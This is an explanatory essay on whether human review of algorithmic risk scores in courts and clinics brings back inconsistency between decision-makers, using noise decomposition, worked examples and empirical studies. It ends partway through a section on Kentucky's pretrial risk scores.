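# Whether human review of algorithmic decisions reintroduces inconsistency

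## What is inconsistency between decision-makers, and where does human review come in?

Inconsistency between decision-makers is the variation in the decisions that different people, or one person at different times, would make on the same case. Psychologists call it noise. For example, a judge might send a man to prison for fraud when a colleague would have given him probation, and two pathologists might disagree about whether the same slide shows a harmless mole or early melanoma. A computer program that applies a fixed formula gives the same result whenever it receives the same inputs, though in practice clerks may enter the inputs differently and developers update the program. This consistency is the basis of an old argument for using algorithms in courts, clinics and public agencies.

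Few of these institutions let the algorithm decide alone. Usually it produces a risk score, a number or category that predicts an outcome such as rearrest or disease. A rule may then turn the score into a recommendation, such as to release or detain someone. In human review, a person may confirm or change the algorithm's output before it takes effect. An override is a final human decision that departs from the recommendation, and a decision-maker's adherence is the share of recommendations they follow.

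Whether human review reintroduces inconsistency depends on what it is compared with. An override adds variation relative to full automation whenever another reviewer would have let the recommendation stand. But algorithmic decisions with human review may still vary less, perhaps much less, than decisions people make without an algorithm. Testing this requires a baseline measure of how much people differ when they work unaided, and that baseline depends on which kind of inconsistency one measures.

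### Bias and noise

The standard account of inconsistency between decision-makers comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. An extract from the book, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describes teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each firing one shot. A team is biased if its shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter across the target.

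Bias is the average error, and noise is the variability of error. As Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an observer can sometimes recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns down the better candidate because she is a woman. But noise shows up only in a set of decisions, which is partly why organisations overlook it.

The two combine in a simple way. Take the distance between each decision and the correct one, square it so that harsh and lenient mistakes cannot cancel, and average the squares. The result obeys the equation

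mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise itself has parts. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, sets out the breakdown:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise is the variation that arises because some decision-makers are harsher or more lenient on average than others. Pattern noise arises because they rank or weigh particular cases differently. For example, one generally lenient judge may be harsh on repeat offenders, and another on people who prey on the elderly. Occasion noise is variation in one person's decisions on the same case at different times, caused by mood, fatigue or the previous case. It is counted as part of pattern noise because a single round of decisions can't show whether a judge's view of a case is stable or temporary.

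Dhar's review calls a judge's tendency toward leniency a bias, which fairly describes that one judge. Across a whole court, though, the differences between lenient and severe judges are level noise, and the court's bias is the average error of all its judges.

### A worked example

Suppose three judges each sentence the same two offenders. The figures are years in prison.

| | Offender 1 | Offender 2 | Judge's average |
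|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Judge C | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Offender 1's three sentences differ from their average of 4 years by 2, 0 and 2 years. The squares of these differences are 4, 0 and 4, with a mean of 2.67. Offender 2's sentences differ from their average of 6 years by 0, 2 and 2 years, so the mean square is again 2.67. System noise² is the average of the two offenders' mean squares, 2.67.

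Level noise depends only on the right-hand column. The judges' averages of 4, 6 and 5 lie 1, 1 and 0 years from the overall average of 5, so level noise² is 2/3, or 0.67.

Pattern noise is the variation that remains after allowing for each judge's general severity. Judge A is a year more lenient than the court average, so A's expected sentences in the two cases are 3 and 5 years. A gave 2 and 6, a year off each time. Judge B is also a year off each time. Judge C's average matches the court's, so C's expected sentences are 4 and 6 years, but C gave 6 and 4. The six squared deviations (1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4) average 2.00. Adding the 0.67 from differences in general severity gives the total of 2.67.

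Three-quarters of the noise in this three-judge court is therefore pattern noise. Judge C is responsible for most of it, even though C would look like the most typical of the three judges if we compared only their average sentences.

The calculations above did not use the correct sentences. If those are 3 years for Offender 1 and 5 for Offender 2, the court is a year too harsh on average, and its mean squared error is 1 + 2.67 = 3.67. If a formula replaced the judges and gave every offender of the first type 6 years and every offender of the second type 8, noise would fall to zero, but bias would rise to 3 years and the mean squared error to 9. The formula would be perfectly consistent but considerably less accurate than the judges. Consistency has value apart from accuracy, because a sentence should not depend on which judge was available, but a fall in noise alone does not establish that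 decisions improved.

### How much people differ without an algorithm

A national survey of US federal judges provides one of the fullest baselines for inconsistency between decision-makers. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) describes how interviewers visited 264 district judges in their chambers in autumn 1979 and gave each of them the same sixteen hypothetical cases. Each case card listed seven facts, including the offence (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and record, and the sum of money involved. The judges could impose any mix of prison, supervision and fine.

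The analysis of sentences covers 208 of the judges and breaks down the variation in prison terms by source. Facts of the case accounted for 45 percent and the judge's general severity for 21 percent. The remaining 34 percent came from interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of factors, such as how a particular judge reacts to a particular fact. In the terms used in *Noise*, the 21 percent is level noise, and most of the 34 percent is pattern noise. Clancy and colleagues trace 22.8 of the 34 percentage points to pairings of a judge with one feature of the case. Half of that came from pairings of a judge with the type of offence, because judges disagreed about how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery. Pattern noise was therefore at least as large as level noise, and together they made up between 44 and 55 percent of the variation.

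In the other parts of the sentence, the facts explained 1 percent of the variation in supervised time, compared with 55 percent for the judge. They explained 4 percent of the variation in fines, compared with 38 percent for the judge.

Clancy and colleagues ask readers to treat these shares as indicators rather than as measures of disparity in real sentences. Each card gave seven facts, far fewer than a real file contains, and the designers set each fact to one of two extreme values (no record or a dozen arrests, under $1,000 or over $100,000). Such sharp differences between cases probably increase the share that the facts explain, and the judge might account for a larger share in an ordinary docket with more middling cases. An earlier experiment in a single region, the Federal Judicial Center's *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), had already found substantial disparity both in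 whether judges would imprison and in the length of term.

Outside the courts, the best-known figure comes from insurance. Kahneman and his co-authors describe an audit in which underwriters at one company independently priced the same risks. Executives expected the quotes to vary by about 10 percent, according to the interview with Nesterak, but the actual figure was about 55 percent. Measured as a share of their average, premiums of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by that much. The audit is known publicly through Kahneman and his co-authors' own account, so it carries less weight than a study with published design and data. The result fits Kahneman's remark, in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), that noise is especially marked among staff whom an organisation treats as interchangeable.

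The judges and underwriters never decided the same case twice, but pathologists have. For *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) recruited 187 pathologists in ten American states and divided 240 skin biopsies among them, so that 36 to 39 people read each slide. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes, from harmless moles to thicker invasive melanoma. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without knowing that they had seen them before.

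Two pathologists looking at the same slide chose the same class 55 percent of the time, while one pathologist looking at it twice chose the same class 67 percent of the time. These doctors therefore contradicted their own earlier reading about three-quarters as often as they contradicted a colleague's. Because occasion noise is a large part of the inconsistency here, sending every slide to a single reader would leave much of it in place.

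Agreement also depended heavily on the type of case. For the most serious class, the second reading matched the first 83 percent of the time, and a colleague's reading matched 77 percent. For moderately abnormal moles, the figures were 35 and 25 percent. The test set had many more of these difficult slides than a clinic would see, and only 10 percent of it was harmless moles, compared with about 83 percent in ordinary practice. After correcting for this mix, Elmore and colleagues estimate that a panel of experienced specialists would confirm roughly 83 percent of everyday diagnoses. The participants also had only one slide per patient and no second opinion or further tests, either of which might have made their diagnoses more consistent.

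### Kappa, or agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Researchers therefore often report kappa, a measure of agreement between raters corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Elmore and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.42 between pathologists and 0.57 between two readings by the same pathologist. Observed agreement between pathologists was 55 percent, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 22 percent, because (0.55 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.42.

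Kappa's correction for chance agreement can be large when one answer dominates. *Towards a New Standard* studied a technique for imaging breast tissue during surgery. In 97.3 percent of 146 evaluations, two pathologists agreed on whether a tumour was present, with a kappa of 0.942. They agreed 98.6 percent of the time on whether the specimen was fit for assessment, but kappa was only 0.651. If both pathologists call nearly every specimen fit, they would agree around 96 percent of the time by chance, so their few disagreements make up a large share of the remaining 4 percent.

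So a kappa from one setting does not transfer easily to another. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review on ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), cites twelve pooled studies in which kappas for grading the lesion ran from 0.23 to 0.78, with most below 0.60. The review cautions that these values are not directly comparable across studies. When a hospital introduces an algorithm, the informative comparison is between the same readers' agreement on the same kind of case with and without it.

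### Two ways to measure inconsistency

The sentencing survey and the biopsy study both gave identical cases to many people who decided independently, then looked at how much the decisions varied. *Noise* calls this a noise audit. It is convenient because the auditor does not need to know the right answer, which in sentencing may not exist. It can also capture level and pattern noise together, and occasion noise as well if participants decide the same cases again later.

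The weakness of this method is that it is artificial. A judge who fills in a card doesn't see a defendant, hear a lawyer or send anyone to prison. Realistic cases are also easier to write in some fields than in others. Dhar observes that it is much easier to establish that two insurance applications are the same than that two crimes are.

The alternative is to study real decisions, which have real stakes and can number many thousands. Many courts assign cases by lottery or rotation, so over hundreds of cases each judge should receive much the same mix. If one judge's average sentence is still a year longer than another's, the judges are the likely explanation. *Randomization in Adjudication* (2009) accepts that such lotteries randomise outcomes on the merits, but lists as one of their benefits a continuing natural experiment on what drives judicial behaviour.

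Each case went to only one judge, so these records don't show what a colleague would have decided. Researchers can compare the judges' average sentences, but this reveals only level noise. In the worked example, they would find 0.67 of the total noise of 2.67. If Judge A added a year to every sentence and Judge B took a year off, all three averages would be 5. Level noise would then be zero, but pattern noise would still be 2.00.

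If one judge grants 20 percent of applications and another grants 50 percent of a comparable pile, they must disagree on at least 30 percent of cases, and could disagree on as many as 70 percent if there are no applications both would grant. Two judges who each grant half could agree on every case or on none. Fischman (2014) argues in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* that such data support objective but limited conclusions about inconsistency between judges.

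*Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, shows how much disagreement averages can miss. The appeals pass through more than one stage of decision, which gives more information about disagreement than a single ruling does. Using this information, the study finds that judges disagree on at least 17 percent of appeals, in a system that approves 14 percent on average. That lower bound is 150 percent larger than the estimate from existing methods, which works out at about 7 percent. The study also rejects the common assumption that a lenient judge approves everything a stricter one would, plus some more, which amounts to finding pattern noise.

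If a court adopts a risk score and its judges' detention rates then converge, the court has reduced level noise. But judges with similar detention rates may still disagree about which people to detain.

### When variation is legitimate

Kahneman and his co-authors define noise as "unwanted variability", so variability that people want doesn't count. Nobody wants all film critics to agree, Kahneman told Nesterak, and a team whose members bring different expertise should produce different partial judgments. Variability is a problem in organisations that intend their decisions to be consistent, whoever makes them.

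Courts and hospitals mostly aim for consistency, but some of the differences in their records are not a problem. Different sentences for different cases are not noise, and cases that look alike in a database may differ in ways it doesn't record. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* makes this point before it compares judges. It says that a gap between two judges is not in itself unwarranted disparity, because justice requires enough discretion to weigh the whole of a case.

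Cases on which the law gives no single answer are harder to classify. Fischman separates inconsistency from legal indeterminacy and from judicial error, which is useful here because two judges can disagree without either having made a mistake. Such cases may be overrepresented in court. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) describes a game-theoretic model by Alvaro Sandroni and Leo Katz in which only the most evenly balanced disputes go to trial, so rulings can look like coin flips even in a healthy legal system. If the model is right, frequent disagreement in the cases judges hear would be weak evidence that the judges are careless.

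Some variation reflects disagreement about what a sentence is for. Clancy and colleagues asked their judges what each sentence was meant to achieve, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the sixteen cases. Where the goal made a difference to prison time, judges who wanted to incapacitate the offender generally gave the longest terms and those who hoped to rehabilitate gave the shortest. Using an algorithm to remove this variation would mean choosing one goal, or a blend of them, for everyone. A legislature may be right to do that, but a table of reduced variances would not show that it had made a choice about punishment.

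The case for tolerating inconsistency is weaker from the defendant's point of view. Dhar acknowledges that some people see pattern noise as judgment fitted to the individual, but replies that it still makes the outcome uncertain. Whether a difference is defensible depends largely on its cause. A reviewer who overrides a score because of a fact it omits has a reason that colleagues could examine and might share. No one would defend an override made because the reviewer was weary late in the afternoon, yet the two overrides look identical in the statistics.

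### Four places for a person

Institutions attach people to algorithms at different points, and the room for inconsistency differs at each.

In the loosest arrangement, a person makes the decision after seeing a score. A judge at a bail hearing, for example, considers the defendant's risk category along with the police report and the lawyers' arguments, and may give it as much weight as seems right. Because the judge still decides, every kind of noise can persist, and judges can also differ in how much weight they give the score. The natural comparison is with the same judges before they had scores.

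In other systems, a person must confirm every output, which stands unless they change it, as when a benefits officer signs off each automated assessment. Human variation enters only through overrides, so an office that never overrode its software would be exactly as consistent as the software. However, its staff might not be reading the files. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an algorithm's output without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong, keeps decisions uniform but defeats the purpose of checking them.

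Other systems send a person only the adverse or the uncertain outputs. An agency might grant applications automatically and have staff look at each proposed refusal. Reviewers can then only make outcomes more lenient, and lenient and strict reviewers will differ in how often they do so. Selecting uncertain outputs has a different rationale. Dhar recommends reserving human attention for true edge cases, but concedes that they are hard to recognise in time. Most decisions would then carry no human noise. Judging by the moderately abnormal moles, the decisions that people did review would probably be of the kind on which they agree least.

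The last form of human review is the appeal, which the law requires in some places. A person looks at a case only if someone contests the result, often after the decision has taken effect, so appeals fit the definition of review somewhat loosely. Reviewers may decide very few cases this way, but differences in who appeals add another source of inconsistency. If two people have the same score and the same grounds for complaint, but only one knows how to appeal, their outcomes can differ even when reviewers are consistent with one another.

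## When would human review restore inconsistency in theory?

Any disagreement between reviewers makes a reviewed system less consistent than full automation. Whether it is also less consistent than people deciding without the algorithm depends on how much weight reviewers give the algorithm's score, how much that weight varies between reviewers, and how far the score is from the judgment they would have made without it.

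### Blending a score with one's own view

Suppose several reviewers assess the same case on a numerical scale, such as the chance out of 100 that a defendant will miss a court date. They all see the same score, A. Reviewer j would have given the figure Xⱼ unaided, and puts a weight wⱼ between 0 and 1 on the score. The final judgement is

Fⱼ = wⱼA + (1 − wⱼ)Xⱼ

A reviewer with a weight of 0 ignores the score, and one with a weight of 1 copies it.

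Let the unaided views have an average of m and a variance of σ², so that σ is their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a view from the average. Let d be the gap between the score and the average view, A − m. The weights have an average of w̄ and a variance of v. Assume for now that a reviewer's weight has nothing to do with their view of the case. Subtracting m from both sides gives

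Fⱼ − m = wⱼd + (1 − wⱼ)(Xⱼ − m)

The first term on the right differs between reviewers only because their weights differ, and it contributes v·d² to the variance. The second term is what survives of the reviewers' own disagreement. It contributes σ² multiplied by the average of (1 − wⱼ)², which equals (1 − w̄)² + v. Because weights and views are independent, the two contributions simply add:

variance of final judgements = [(1 − w̄)² + v]σ² + v·d²

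Under full automation, every weight in the formula is 1 and the variance is zero, so any reviewer who departs from the score adds some variance. With no algorithm, every weight is 0 and the variance is σ², so review is less consistent than unaided judgement only if the formula gives a variance above σ².

If σ = 10 and every reviewer uses a weight of 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 5, however far away the score is. If half the reviewers instead use 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average weight is still 0.5, but v is 0.16 and the variance rises from 25 to 41 + 0.16d².

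| Standard deviation of final judgements | d = 0 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone uses 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half use 0.1, half use 0.9 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 20, the sceptical half moves 2 points towards the score on average and the trusting half moves 18, so the group's members differ slightly more than they did without the score. With these weights, the break-even gap is about 1.9 times σ. Gaps that large should be uncommon if the score and the reviewers' judgements are based on the same facts, but they are also where people most want a reviewer to look.

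The kind of noise depends on whether the score differs from the reviewers' own judgments in a consistent direction. If the score is harsher in nearly every case, reviewers who trust it become harsher on average than those who don't, which is level noise. If it is harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, the differences may cancel out in the reviewers' averages and leave only pattern noise.

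### How much weight people give a score

Doctors have produced something close to the half-and-half example. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave 157 British general practitioners twenty written descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The doctors estimated each patient's risk, saw an established risk calculator's estimate, and could then revise their own.

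The doctors gave the calculator an average weight of 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.41. They ignored it in 29.0 percent of responses and adopted its figure outright in 27.2 percent. Only 12 percent of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. With this mean and standard deviation, and σ still at 10, the formula gives standard deviations of 6.2, 7.4 and 10.3 at gaps of 0, 10 and 20, almost the same as in the example.

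These figures probably overstate the problem a little. The 0.41 pools all responses, so it includes any tendency of the whole group to trust the calculator more for some patients than for others, whereas v should cover only differences between reviewers on the same patient. The experiment also gives direct evidence of convergence. The doctors' estimates were on average 16.5 points from the calculator's before they saw it and 6.4 points away afterwards. Two doctors' estimates can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the calculator's, so on average two doctors would differ by at most about 33 points before seeing it and about 13 afterwards.

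Most people give advice less weight than these doctors did. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with about 17,000 participants. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. If reviewers differed only by that much, little inconsistency would return. For example, if half moved 32 percent and half moved 48 percent, the standard deviation at a gap of 20 would be 6.3, well below the 10 for unaided reviewers. The danger comes from wide differences between individuals, which these averages don't show.

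Some of those differences come from experience with the tool. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to judge the proportions of blue and orange in a display, then let them revise their answers after seeing a computer's recommendation. Participants saw the right answer after each trial. They gave accurate recommendations a weight of 0.57 and cut it to 0.32 when the researchers made the recommendations worse. When the original accuracy returned, the weight rose only to 0.46. A reviewer who has recently seen a tool fail may therefore discount a score that a colleague accepts. The same reviewer may also weigh identical scores differently in different months, an inconsistency known as occasion noise.

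People's weights may be less polarised than they appear. Researchers usually round weights below 0 up to 0 and weights above 1 down to 1. Love and colleagues found that this rounding created the apparent clusters at 0 and 1 in their data. In that data, 26 percent of responses fell outside the range, probably because people were using a mouse imprecisely. This is less of a concern for the medical result, because the doctors typed in whole numbers and Pálfi and colleagues had to adjust only 3 percent of responses.

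### When weight depends on opinion

The formula assumes that reviewers who disagree with the score trust it as much as those who agree. Suppose, for example, that half the reviewers would say 40, half would say 60, and the score is 60. The average view is 50, so σ and d are both 10. If weights of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally common in both groups, the final judgements are 42, 58, 60 and 60, with a standard deviation of 7.5, as the formula predicts.

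If instead everyone at 40 is a sceptic, they finish at 42 while the others stay at 60, and the standard deviation is 9. If everyone at 40 trusts the score, they finish at 58 and the standard deviation is 1. The average weight on the score is 0.5 in all three versions. Review preserves the most disagreement when the people whose views are furthest from the score are also the least willing to move towards it.

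Experiments give only limited support for that pattern. Love and colleagues fitted three models to each participant, in which the weight given to advice stays constant, rises with the distance of the advice, or falls with it. They focused on the two phases with accurate recommendations, where the constant-weight model fit best for 77 of the 89 people in at least one phase and for 36 in both. Four people consistently gave distant advice more weight, and nobody consistently gave it less.

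The doctors came closer to the pattern. They changed their estimates more when the calculator's estimate was further from their own, but each increase in distance added slightly less change. Pálfi and colleagues also found that doctors who were more certain of their first estimate changed it less. If the most certain reviewers in an office also hold the most extreme views, the formula will underestimate how much the reviewers still differ.

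### Yes-or-no decisions

Many reviewers don't produce a number. They confirm a recommendation or override it. Let p be the share of a large pool of reviewers who would override the recommendation in a given case, and pick two of them at random. The chance that the first overrides and the second does not is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so

probability of disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

This is zero when everyone would override or nobody would, and it peaks at 50 percent when the pool splits evenly.

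An overall override rate is the average of p across cases, and it is a poor measure of consistency. Take a rate of 18 percent, the figure for a court discussed later. If all the judges would override the same 18 percent of cases, they never disagree. If overrides fall at random, so that p is 0.18 in every case, two judges disagree in 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 30 percent of cases. If the judges split evenly over 36 percent of cases and all follow the recommendation in the rest, two judges disagree in 18 percent. About 30 percent is the most that the average pair in a large pool can reach at this override rate, but a particular pair could reach 36 percent if each judge overrode 18 percent of cases and they never overrode the same one.

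Full automation would bring all these figures to zero. To compare review with unaided decisions, we need to know what the reviewers would have decided alone. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, offer a convenient way to model this. A reviewer forms an initial judgement, and if the recommendation contradicts it, accepts the recommendation with a probability that depends on the person and the case. Otherwise the initial judgement stands. If a share h of reviewers initially disagrees with the recommendation, and each of them gives way with probability a, the share who override is

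p = h(1 − a)

Suppose 30 percent of reviewers initially disagree with a recommendation and give way 40 percent of the time. Then p, the share who override the recommendation, is again 0.18. Two reviewers who see the recommendation would disagree with each other about 30 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for two unaided reviewers.

Now suppose that 95 percent of reviewers would release a defendant, the recommendation is to detain, and half of those who object give way. Two reviewers would disagree 9.5 percent of the time without the recommendation and about 50 percent of the time with it, because it splits a group that almost entirely agreed. In this model, a recommendation that most reviewers already favour can only reduce disagreement, while one that most oppose increases it unless nearly all of its opponents accept it or nearly all refuse.

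A score can also make reviewers' decisions less consistent, even when it brings their estimates closer together. Suppose reviewers detain anyone whose risk they put at 60 or more, and their unaided estimates for one person follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. About 16 percent of reviewers would detain that person, and two reviewers picked at random would disagree about 27 percent of the time. If every reviewer averaged their own estimate with a score of 70, the standard deviation would halve, but the mean would rise to 60, exactly at the threshold, and disagreement would rise to 50 percent. With a score of 50, disagreement would instead fall to about 4 percent.

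Estimates can also change a lot without changing any decision. The bowel cancer experiment measured how inclined doctors were to refer each patient to a specialist. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) found that after doctors saw the calculator's figure, their inclination changed 26 percent of the time, but their decision switched only 3 percent of the time.

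### Reviewing or advising on only some cases

If an agency reviews only a share of its cases and automates the rest, reviewers can disagree only on that share. The overall disagreement rate is the share reviewed multiplied by the disagreement rate within it. If people review 20 percent of cases and randomly override 18 percent of those, two reviewers would disagree on about 6 percent of the whole caseload. If the agency sends people its hardest cases and they split evenly on each, the rate is 10 percent. That is the maximum for an average pair, since disagreement can't exceed half of the reviewed cases. The calculation assumes that a fixed rule selects the cases. If staff choose which cases to review, differences in their choices add more variation.

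Giving advice on only some cases would restore inconsistency. Wolczynski and colleagues propose a program that makes a recommendation only when the reviewer will probably accept it and the likely gain justifies the effort of reconsidering. In the other cases, the reviewer decides alone, as inconsistently as without the program. The program also learns from one person's past decisions and reactions to advice, so two reviewers might get different recommendations on the same file. They would then lose the shared starting point that an ordinary score provides, which makes their decisions more consistent. Simulations with artificial reviewers suggest that such tailoring improves a person's accuracy, but they measure how well one reviewer performs with one program, not how often reviewers agree.

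### Seeing the score first

In the medical and colour experiments, people gave their own estimate before they saw the advice. Anchoring is the pull of an initial figure on later judgement. Pálfi and colleagues list anchoring on one's own first estimate among the proposed reasons why people usually move too little towards advice. But a reviewer who sees the score before making an estimate can anchor on the score instead.

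Suppose that reading the score first pulls each reviewer's own view 40 percent of the way towards it, and that the reviewer then blends this altered view with the score as before. Every final judgement ends up 40 percent closer to the score, so the standard deviation also falls by 40 percent. With a uniform weight of 0.5, it drops from 5 to 3. In the half-and-half example at a gap of 20, it drops from 10.2 to 6.1, which is below the unaided 10. A reviewer who believes they are giving the score a weight of 0.5 is in effect giving it 0.7.

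The 40 percent is only an illustration, since neither experiment compared the two orders. But with any pull of this kind, reviewers who see the score first will vary less than reviewers who commit to a judgement first, because their own views are less independent of the score.

### Agreement and accuracy

Greater agreement is an improvement only if reviewers converge on something reasonable. Suppose the reviewers' unaided judgements of a case average out to the correct figure, with a standard deviation of σ = 10. Their mean squared error is then 100. If they all see a score that is 20 points too high and give it a weight of 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 5, but the average judgement is now 10 points too high, so the mean squared error rises to 25 + 100 = 125.

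Reviewers have become twice as consistent but slightly less accurate. Full automation would have been far worse, with a mean squared error of 20² = 400, so review corrects much of the algorithm's error even though the algorithm makes the reviewers less accurate. Averaging a noisy judgement with a moderately biased one can be more accurate than using either alone. If the score were only 10 points too high, for example, the mean squared error would be 50 for the two combined, compared with 100 for either unaided people or full automation.

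Consulting more reviewers doesn't remove an error they share. In this example, the average of many reviewers would be almost exactly right if they worked unaided, but 10 points too high if they had all seen the score that was 20 points too high. A second opinion therefore offers less protection if the second reviewer has seen the same score, and the two reviewers' agreement may be falsely reassuring.

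The same thing can happen with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a recommendation is wrong and 60 percent of reviewers initially see that it is wrong, but 70 percent of those accept it anyway. Only 18 percent of all reviewers then override it. The chance that two reviewers agree rises from 52 to about 70 percent, but about 67 of those 70 percentage points are cases where both accept the mistake.

People can learn to discount poor advice if they get feedback on its quality. The participants in the colour experiment saw the right answer after every trial and soon put less weight on poor recommendations. Love and colleagues found that participants gave the first poor recommendation an average weight of 0.50 before they had any feedback on it, compared with 0.59 on the trial before. Many official reviewers get no such feedback. A judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would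 have come back to court.

Accuracy and consistency can improve together. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of reducing inconsistency between human decision-makers, and all the treatments that significantly improved both accuracy and consistency relied on explicit or implicit algorithmic assistance. That supports the formula's prediction for ordinary conditions, when the score is fairly good and most people give it some weight.

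### A simulation that appears to disagree

Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied find that replacing noisy human advice with noiseless algorithmic advice does not make a group's decisions less variable. This seems to contradict the derivation. Their article, *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (PLOS ONE, December 2025), describes an agent-based model, a simulation in which artificial individuals follow simple rules while researchers observe the overall result.

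Four decision-makers, whom the article likens to police officers on patrol, wander at random among 1,000 residents, 900 of whom are "bad". On meeting a resident, an officer draws a prior belief z, between 0 and 1, that the resident is bad. Advice then changes the belief to

z* = z^β + ε

The officer detains the resident for 100 time steps if z* is at least 0.5. The exponent β is the bias of the advice. Values below 1 make intervention more likely, values above 1 make it less likely, and 1 is neutral. The random shock ε lies between −c and c, where c is 0 for an algorithm and 0.25 or 0.5 for a human adviser. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied tried nine values of β with each value of c, and ran every combination 50 times for 6,000 steps.

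Biased advice strongly changed how many residents the officers detained, and noise in the advice weakened this effect. But noisy advice did not make the totals vary more across the 50 runs. The variation came from chance encounters on patrol, and it shrank when the researchers had residents queue in front of the officers instead. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied conclude that algorithmic advice does not necessarily reduce variability, and they question whether noise audits can trace a group's variation to individuals.

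The result on bias fits the derivation, in which a shared score moves the average judgement by w̄ × d. The result on variability concerns a different quantity, the spread of total detentions between runs. The model includes no comparison of two officers' decisions about the same resident. Each officer draws a fresh belief at every encounter, so high and low draws largely cancel over a long patrol. Totals can therefore be steady even when officers disagree about individual residents, just as judges with similar grant rates can disagree about individual cases.

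Noisy advice makes officers less consistent in two examples calculated from the model's rule, both assuming that prior beliefs (z) are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When β is 0.5 and advice is noiseless, an officer detains whenever z is at least 0.25, which happens 75 percent of the time, so two officers who met the same resident would disagree 37.5 percent of the time. Noisy advice, with c at 0.5, lowers the chance of detention to two-thirds and raises disagreement to 44 percent. When β is 2, noise raises disagreement from 41 to 44 percent.

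At β = 1 the officers disagree half the time with or without noise. This shows a larger difference from a risk score, because neutral advice in this model leaves the officer's prior belief unchanged and gives no information about the resident. The officers have no common figure A to move towards, so the simulation could not have shown the convergence that a shared score produces. The simulation also does not undermine noise audits, which compare decisions on the same case.

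In Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied's simulations of biased groups, noise moved both the hesitant and the aggressive officers towards the results of an uncertain group. Noise therefore seems to weaken the influence of both prior beliefs and the advice. This differs slightly from their own description, which also has noise making decision-makers revert to their prior beliefs.

In their simulations of a population split between hesitant and aggressive officers, advice in favour of intervention changed behaviour, but advice against it had almost no effect. The updating rule explains at least part of this difference. A hesitant belief of 0.25 reaches the threshold for detention when β falls to 0.5, whereas an aggressive belief of 0.75 drops below it only when β exceeds about 2.4, and the simulations did not go above 2. Real reviewers may not update their beliefs this way, but the example shows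 that whether advice unites a divided group could depend on which decision it recommends.

The article recommends noisier human advice where an organisation can't test an algorithm properly, because noise reduces the effect of a severe bias. Giving the algorithm less weight would also reduce that effect, without adding randomness. In the earlier example, where the algorithm's score is 20 points too high, lowering the weight every reviewer gives it from 0.5 to 0.3 would cut the mean squared error from 125 to 85, below the 100 for unaided reviewers.

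## Do risk scores make judges decide more alike?

If judges give a shared risk score roughly the same weight, their decisions should become more alike. Reformers have made a similar prediction. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), for instance, argues that better information about defendants can, in theory, help judges make more consistent decisions about bail and pretrial release.

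American judges who receive risk scores still differ widely in whom they release, so human discretion leaves courts far less consistent than they would be if they applied each recommendation automatically. It is much harder to tell whether the scores have made judges more or less alike, because researchers seem rarely to have measured how much judges differ both with and without them.

### How a score reaches a judge

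In Kentucky, judges usually set bail over the telephone. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the system the state used from 2011 to 2013. After an arrest, a pretrial officer, who was a court employee, interviewed the defendant and answered twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. The total, out of 24, put the defendant in a low, moderate or high risk category. Within a day the officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and gave the category but not the points. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release.

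At first the category came with no recommendation. From June 2011, a new state law made release without money bail the recommended default in all low- and moderate-risk cases, about 90 percent of the total. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

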